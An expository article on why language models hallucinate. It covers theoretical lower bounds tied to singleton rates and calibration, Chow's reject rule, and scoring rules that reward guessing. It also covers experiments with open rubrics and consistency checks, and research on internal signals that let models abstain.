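- **It rejects a valid text.** Suppose the source produces rejected texts with probability r. All of them are valid, so they make up r/2 of the test and add r to 2m. The model produces rejected texts with a probability of at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can belong to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors.

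Adding the two contributions gives the theorem.

### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of the training text and counts as valid, and a model outputs nothing else. Its error rate is 0. The classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects everything else, including the other 90% of valid text, so m is 0.45. The model produces "I don't know" with probability 1 and the source produces it with probability 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The lower bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 − |V|/|E|, which is negative and so gives no information.

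A model that only repeats its training text also makes no errors. In the birthday example, it would assign probability 1/800 to each of the 800 statements it has seen. Then m is still 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so the bound is again below zero.

However, both models are bad predictors, because they give probability 0 to text that the source produces. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(x) over texts from the source, and this loss is infinite for both models.

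Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason why pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is the model's probability of T minus the source's, which has absolute value δ. If δ isn't 0, changing s slightly in one direction would reduce the loss. So if a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and training has brought it to a minimum of the loss, its δ should be close to 0. The argument concerns the loss on everything the source might produce, so it doesn't cover a model that has merely memorised its sample.

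Calibration of this kind doesn't require knowledge. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability also has a δ of 0, although nearly everything it writes is false.

Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated and that post-training changes this. Before reinforcement learning, but not after it, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often those answers were right. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, which concerns how often a model generates each fact.

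The theorem therefore restricts base models, and post-training can avoid errors only by increasing δ, though a larger δ does not guarantee fewer errors. If post-training makes our birthday model pick one date at random for each of the 200 unfamiliar people and always give that date, δ rises to about 0.2 and the bound disappears, but the model is wrong just as often as before.

According to *Innovation*, the model instead has to give up innovation, defined as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. In the framework of Kalai and Vempala, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it does innovate, it will hallucinate with high probability. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that few of them are. In our example, any birthday the model gives for an unfamiliar person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether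 or not the model is calibrated. So giving up calibration helps only if the model stops making new claims, which it can do by abstaining, provided that "I don't know" appears in the training text.

*Innovation* also proves, without extra assumptions, a bound that doesn't weaken as the training text grows. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds does weaken, which might suggest that enough text would eliminate hallucination. All of these results exclude cases in which a model can work out new truths from what it has learned, as it can with arithmetic.

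The calibrated model in our example already has the information needed to abstain. For each of the 800 familiar people, it gives nearly all the probability to one date, while for each of the other 200 it spreads the probability over 365 dates. That spread shows that any date it gives would be a guess. It guesses anyway because its training rewards matching the text. Kalai and Vempala similarly say that studies in which models could detect their own hallucinations are consistent with their theorem, since even a "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

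### Facts that appear only once

In practice, we can't count the facts that a training text leaves out, so Kalai and Vempala use an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. The estimated probability that the next mention will be of someone new is the share of mentions whose birthday appears only once, which is 2/10. This share is called the *singleton rate*, or the *monofact rate* in the earlier paper.

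To see why this works, suppose we draw N + 1 mentions at random. The last one names a new person if and only if that person appears exactly once among all N + 1. Each mention is equally likely to be last, so the probability that the last one names a new person equals the expected singleton rate among all N + 1 mentions. When N is large, one extra mention hardly changes this rate, so we can estimate it from the N mentions we have.

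Theorem 3 of Kalai and colleagues applies this to *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training text consists of N questions, each followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that receive a correct answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any method of training produces a model for which

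err ≥ sr − 2/L − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where L is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays in a fixed format, L is 364.

If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 there is no positive lower bound. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer in its training data and otherwise guesses or abstains in the same proportions as the source. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

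Kalai and colleagues prove the lower bound by considering questions that the training text never answers. Training doesn't depend on the correct answers to these questions, so we can imagine choosing them after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 30% of the possible answers to one such question. It then wrongly rejects the correct answer with probability 70% and wrongly accepts a random incorrect answer with probability 30%. The average is 50% whatever percentage the classifier accepts, so it does no better than chance on these questions. Theorem 1 doubles the classifier's misclassification rate, which gives approximately the probability that the source answers a question the model has never seen answered. The singleton rate estimates this probability.

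Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the first figure, the singleton rate, is a share of mentions rather than of people. Suppose a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. Then 20% of the people appear only once, but they account for 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The error rate in the theorem also gives more weight to questions that come up more often in the training text, so it is not the share of people whose birthdays the model would get wrong.

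### Adding abstentions to the training text

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the lower bound, even if base models imitate that text, because Theorem 3 already allows for such examples.

A calibrated model learns how often the source abstains on each kind of question, which need not match what the model doesn't know. Suppose the source answers one in ten birthday questions with "I don't know", whoever the question is about. A calibrated model will do the same for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and will guess the other nine times. If such people account for 20% of questions, abstaining lowers the model's error rate only from about 20% to about 18%.

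To eliminate the errors, the source would have to abstain on every question whose answer is missing from the model's training text. But the source has those answers and would sometimes give them. Which facts a model misses also depends on the examples in its training text, so developers would need to identify a particular model's gaps before they could write the right abstentions for it.

The proof needs only a small adjustment to allow for abstentions. Kalai and colleagues treat every "I don't know" as the same example, whatever the question, so all the abstentions together add at most one singleton, and Turing's estimate works almost as before.

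### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 3 assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, as when a prompt specifies the date format. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be written in several ways. The assumption also makes δ easier to measure, because we can compare the probabilities the model assigns to samples from the source with those it assigns to text it generates. Kalai and Vempala don't need the assumption because they define calibration by the facts in a text rather than by its wording, but they concede that calibration defined this way may be infeasible to measure.

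The theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption doesn't hold. That seems likely if users ask unusual questions. But if they mostly ask about people as famous as Einstein, the error rate could be much lower than the singleton rate.

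If a model can look up facts when it answers, Theorem 3 no longer applies, because the answer may depend on information that was missing from its training. Theorem 1 still holds, but search can make the misclassification rate small. Kalai and colleagues argue that search is not a panacea. They say that a search may fail to find an answer, in which case most benchmarks still reward a guess, and that it may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

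The singleton rate also doesn't explain every hallucination. Base models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory because capitals appear many times in training text. But chatbots have often invented references, even though books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in bibliographies, CVs and publication lists. These errors don't contradict a lower bound, but they need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles, and that access to a database, even one built only from their training text, could help.

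Some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which chooses each word by looking only at the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them the same way, and it is wrong at least half the time if they are equally common. More training text would not help. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are a similar case, since another model, DeepSeek-R1, counts them correctly by spelling the word out before answering.

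The trigram example follows from another of their theorems, which covers questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain. Its lower bound doesn't include δ, so a model can't lower it by being miscalibrated.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training small models on data with different singleton rates. They started with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each training set contained 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false outputs rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

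A perfectly calibrated model should have had an error rate close to the singleton rate, not half of it. But the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which lowers the bound. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to how the three quantities are related rather than strictly checking it, because the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets. A bigram model also produces falsehoods by joining parts of different facts, so its errors may partly reflect the model's weakness.

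They then fine-tuned four older neural language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. To test the role of calibration, they kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models overconfident by repeating some training examples. With the smallest T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

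The effect was different for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model more likely to state facts it has learned well and less likely to state uncertain ones. If so, the model makes fewer errors partly by saying a narrower range of things, like the generators that avoid errors by giving up breadth. Miao and Kearns also warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

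In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise treats the simulations as confirming the prediction of Kalai and Vempala, who were the paper's reviewers. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but the neural models were small, and Miao and Kearns changed the singleton rate during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The training data also contained only facts and no examples of "I don't know", so the experiments don't test the extension of the bound to text that contains abstentions.

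## When declining is the better answer: thresholds and scoring

A calibrated base model guesses unfamiliar birthdays because pretraining rewards it for matching text. Developers can reward something else in post-training and testing, but they first have to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked this out for pattern recognition systems, such as a program that reads handwritten digits and can pass an unclear one to a person. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as giving one penalty for errors and another for declining, so the system should decline whenever answering has the higher expected penalty.

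### The reject rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which we call the *correctness threshold*, t. The last column of the table gives the expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

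| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The same answer is worth giving at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 3. If a right answer is worth R points instead of 1, the threshold becomes L/(R + L).

We can reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, then answering is better whenever p is above t. Each score on this scale is the earlier score multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, so both scales rank models in the same order.

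For example, Model A from the first section answered 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Model B declined 30 of them and answered 55 correctly and 15 wrongly. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 55 − 15L, so B does better when L is above 0.2. The threshold at L = 0.2 is 1/6, which is also the share of the 30 declined questions that A answered correctly. At a penalty of 3, A scores −60 and B scores 10. At a penalty of 9, B scores −80, while declining every question would score 0.

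The rule also gives the fewest errors for any given coverage. If a model may answer only 70 of 100 questions, it should choose the 70 it is most likely to get right, because swapping any of them for another would raise the expected number of errors. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from changes in the share of rejected items as the threshold changes. If a model declines 3 more questions in 100 when we raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81, about 20% of its answers to those 3 would have been wrong. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone marking an answer.

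All of this assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they are inaccurate. Suppose a model estimates that an answer is 80% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%. At a penalty of 1, this error does no harm because both figures are above the threshold. At a penalty of 3, the model answers when it should decline and loses 0.6 points on average.

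### Accuracy sets the threshold at zero

Accuracy counts only right answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Because a wrong answer carries no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is also 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes. They assume a finite set of possible responses, at least one of which the grader will accept, so some answer must have a positive probability of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays scores about 10 points more than one that declines them all, but it also makes about 3,640 false statements.

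OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA shows how penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues reported that o4-mini gave slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%) but far more wrong ones (75% against 26%). o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. At a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both do worse than a model that always declines, which scores 0.

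The small lead in accuracy is also weak evidence of which model knows more. The instruction to make a best guess raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8%. When Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini the same instruction, its accuracy stayed at about 20% because it had already been guessing.

SimpleQA was designed to measure more than accuracy. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible without attempting those it is unsure of. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a software version of the test, also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right.

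The F-score discourages guessing only weakly. It equals 2c/(n + a) for c right answers and a attempts on n questions. One more attempt raises it, on average, if the chance of being right is above c/(n + a), which is half the current F-score. This threshold is never above 50% and is lower for weaker models. The F-score of gpt-5-thinking-mini is about 0.30, so the model would improve its score by answering any question it had more than a 15% chance of getting right.

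### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is in ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. Nine of the benchmarks mark each answer, or each part of one, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code fixes a software problem; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

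The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

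The survey is small, and it shows that an incentive exists but not how strongly developers respond to it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise for these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, since Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks when they release models. But Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models towards different scores to see which hallucinates more.

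### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the marking scheme in advance and can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Language models usually can't, because most earlier tests with penalties applied them during scoring without telling the model.

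Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which add the scoring rule to each question. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the question might end with the rule that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. (Their 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, but 0.75/0.25 is 3.) At a threshold of 0, the instruction is to make a best guess even if unsure. They want to add such rules to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other benchmarks still reward guessing.

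Stating the scoring rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. If a test hides its penalty for errors, a model that often declines and one that often guesses may differ only because they answer as if the penalty were different. When the question states the penalty, the same model can guess if the penalty is zero and decline if it is high, so it could in principle score best at every penalty.

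### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers and judges whether they are consistent.
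3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The idea is that a model tends to give the same answer each time when it has learned a fact, and different answers when it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

The table shows the average score per question without the method and then with it.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
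|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the method reduces wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions and right answers from 49 to 42. With 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, it raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.23.

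With open rubrics, the method improves every model's score at every penalty tested, including 0. Abstaining can't help when the penalty is 0, so for that case Kalai and colleagues replaced the third step with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains at 0 come from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

The second column also shows that the method is worthwhile even when the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty lets a system abstain when errors are penalised without losing accuracy when they are not. It also changed the models' own behaviour, but by different amounts. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the consistency check did, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46.

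Kalai and colleagues also tested penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below 0 at both penalties, so each would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three quarters of a model's definite answers were right, even though each question included an instruction to answer only if at least 75% sure.

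This is good evidence of overconfidence. But Gemini 3 Pro answers 71% of the questions correctly, and a model that answered none would be more useful only to someone who loses three or nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that better evaluations should help developers decide where a model should be between putting accuracy above all else and always saying "I don't know".

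### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Other experiments suggest that models respond to stated penalties less reliably than these results imply. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They told the models to maximise their expected score, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses an average of about 9 points per question.

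The models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more at higher penalties. The two studies used different models, questions and instructions, so we can't tell which difference matters. Models may be better at detecting when they lack an obscure fact than when they have made a mistake in a calculation.

Even a model that abstains more may be reacting to the prompt's wording rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions when given the rule as Kalai and colleagues word it. Adding a line that told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without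 it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, unless the stated threshold changes its estimate of being right. One model broke this condition on up to 40% of questions. Moon also tried prompts that contained the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, so the model only had to choose whether to give the answer. The average result was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

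Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not as the rule requires. GPT-4o, for instance, declined to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

A developer can also apply Chow's rule outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and had a program compare that probability with the threshold. Coverage fell as it should as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method clearly scored higher than the "I abstain" instruction, but at 0.75 the difference was uncertain. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and tested the system on another set about less popular subjects, the probabilities were no longer accurate. The program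 still applied the rule correctly, but at 0.75 the system scored worse than one that always abstains.

### Users who state no penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. A model could follow every open rubric perfectly and still guess too readily in ordinary use, where no penalty is stated and it has to assume one. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above 0 fits that ranking, so the guidelines don't determine a specific threshold.

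No single default would suit every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false figure for how much weight a lift can carry. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. A test could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly by matching penalties to the harm without stating them, but its designers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

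It would still be useful to know whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty, because a hospital or law firm building a product on a language model can put a threshold in the standing instructions, even if its users never mention one. For a general chatbot, the developer has to choose the default threshold, and open rubrics don't help with that choice.

Another objection is that a score with only three outcomes leaves out most of the ways people express doubt. At a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure of a date should decline. A person who is equally unsure might say "probably 1923, but check", or give only the decade. Kalai and colleagues call their scheme a "false trichotomy" for this reason, but defend it as better than one with only two outcomes. Someone unsure of Kalai's birthday could truthfully say it is in autumn, but a grader who expects a day and a month has no obvious mark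 for that answer.

Hedged replies also make the results depend on the grader. Moon compared two graders, a language model that judged whether a reply amounted to an abstention and a simple program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one of the models tested, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

### Penalties in newer tests

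Several tests have penalised wrong answers since the preprint appeared in September 2025. The main index of *AA-Omniscience*, published two months later, deducts a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite a "net score" with the same penalty in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. They consider a threshold of 50% too low for some uses and too high for others, but arguably better than zero.

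*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) states its scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 4 points, a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2, and abstaining earns 0. The paper removes the correct option from each question, so abstaining is always best. But the confidence thresholds for answering are only 11%, 20% and 33%, and in the version that gives no other hint, the model isn't told that the right answer may be missing. If a question had four options and the model believed one was right, a random guess would seem to have a 25% chance of being correct, which is enough to justify answering at the two lower penalties. A wrong answer may therefore show that the model assumed one of the options was right, not that it ignored the scoring rule.

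Kalai and colleagues wanted the mainstream benchmarks to change, but these examples are specialised tests of knowledge or abstention, and none is an open-rubric version of a mainstream benchmark.

There is also little evidence so far that new scoring has changed how models behave. OpenAI built gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines far more often than o4-mini, before it published the proposal. But a later model, GPT-5.5, rarely declined when it didn't know the answer, according to the blog Live in the Future. Released in April 2026, it got 57% of the questions on *AA-Omniscience* right, the highest accuracy recorded until then, and gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions. That implies about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about 19. With a penalty of 1, a model can earn a good score by knowing more, even if it still guesses at most of what it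 doesn't know.

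## What a model can tell about its own gaps, and fine-tuning on it

Chow's rule requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. A language model can supply one only if something measurable in its output or internal calculations differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have looked for this difference in token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence and its internal activations.

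### How to measure uncertainty

Token probabilities need the least extra computation of any measure because the model calculates them anyway. For multiple-choice questions, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, from the probability p of each option. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives each option 25%, the entropy is 1.39. Free-text answers are harder to measure this way because "3 July" and "July 3rd" split the probability of a single date between them.

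Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. In one experiment, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) collects ten answers and calculates the entropy of their frequencies. Seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon" give 0.61, while ten different answers give 2.30. *Semantic entropy* refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each question, and a model that repeats the same misconception ten times looks certain.

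We can also ask the model how sure it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but the predictions were less reliable on new kinds of question. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's small Gemma 2 models whether they were sure they knew a certain film, song, city or basketball player. The models leaned towards "yes" even for names about which they had got every tested fact wrong. Moon's probabilities, which came from asking small models whether their answers were correct, stopped being accurate when the subject changed.

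The last method uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates between reading the question and choosing a token. Researchers record them for questions whose outcome they know, then train a small classifier to predict the outcome. Success is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a signal correctly ranks a random pair of questions with different outcomes. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Ferrando and colleagues found a single pattern of activation in the chat version of Gemma 2B that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, before the model had written anything. The same pattern is active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

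### The measures compared

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The task was to distinguish answerable questions from three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

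Their simplest signal is the *commit-abstain margin*. They compute it before the model writes its first token, by subtracting the highest score among tokens that typically begin an abstention from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

The table gives averages over the ten models and three datasets.

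| Signal | AUROC | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers | 0.53 | 55% |
| Agreement between different models | 0.67 | 67% |
| Commit-abstain margin | 0.78 | 69% |
| HaMI, a classifier that uses full activations | 0.84 | 79% |
| Classifier that uses selected components | 0.86 | 81% |

The activations therefore contain information about answerability that the models don't fully use when generating their first token. With the best classifier, the system also abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%, so the classifier did not gain accuracy by declining more often.

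Comparing repeated answers can still be useful, despite the low score for semantic entropy. A model can misread a passage the same way every time, so its answers agree even though the question has no answer. But on obscure facts, where guesses vary, the two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment removed many wrong answers. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues provides little evidence about such facts because it excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. A classifier that detects when a document is missing may not detect when a model fails to recall a fact, such as someone's birthday.

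The classifiers also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples from the same datasets they were tested on. On two datasets it had not been trained on, the best classifier still beat the margin for every model, but its average lead in accuracy fell from 12.2 to 6.9 percentage points.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues studied what a model's activations represent using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break each activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some directions were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four types of name. One direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" but not on the correct versions.

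They then tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the chat models' activations. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions. Strengthening the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. When they altered the model's parameters so it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, it declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

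The autoencoders were trained on activations from the base model, before anyone had trained it to decline. This suggests that post-training can connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know". The experiments don't show that the signal alone determines whether the model abstains in normal use, because the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations they changed. The "unknown" direction also reduces the model's attention to the name, which makes it harder to recall facts about it. Some of the extra abstentions may therefore occur because the model failed to recall those facts.

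In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, each active on a particular kind of text, and followed the connections between them. They then changed the same features in the original model to check whether its replies changed as predicted.

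When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switch on a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to this reply, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball".

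Lindsey and colleagues could make the model hallucinate an apparently random sport, in some cases chess, by strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, which held back the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. On this account, such confident errors happen because a familiar name can activate the "known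 answer" features even when the model lacks the requested fact.

The evidence is a few selected examples, with no error rates over a large set of questions. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

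### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine the commit-abstain margin. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and an *MLP*, which processes the information at each position. Each head and MLP contributes to every token's final score, so we can divide the margin into their separate contributions.

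To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate first toward 1 and then toward 0. The components whose gates resisted this push form the *commit-abstain circuit*, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

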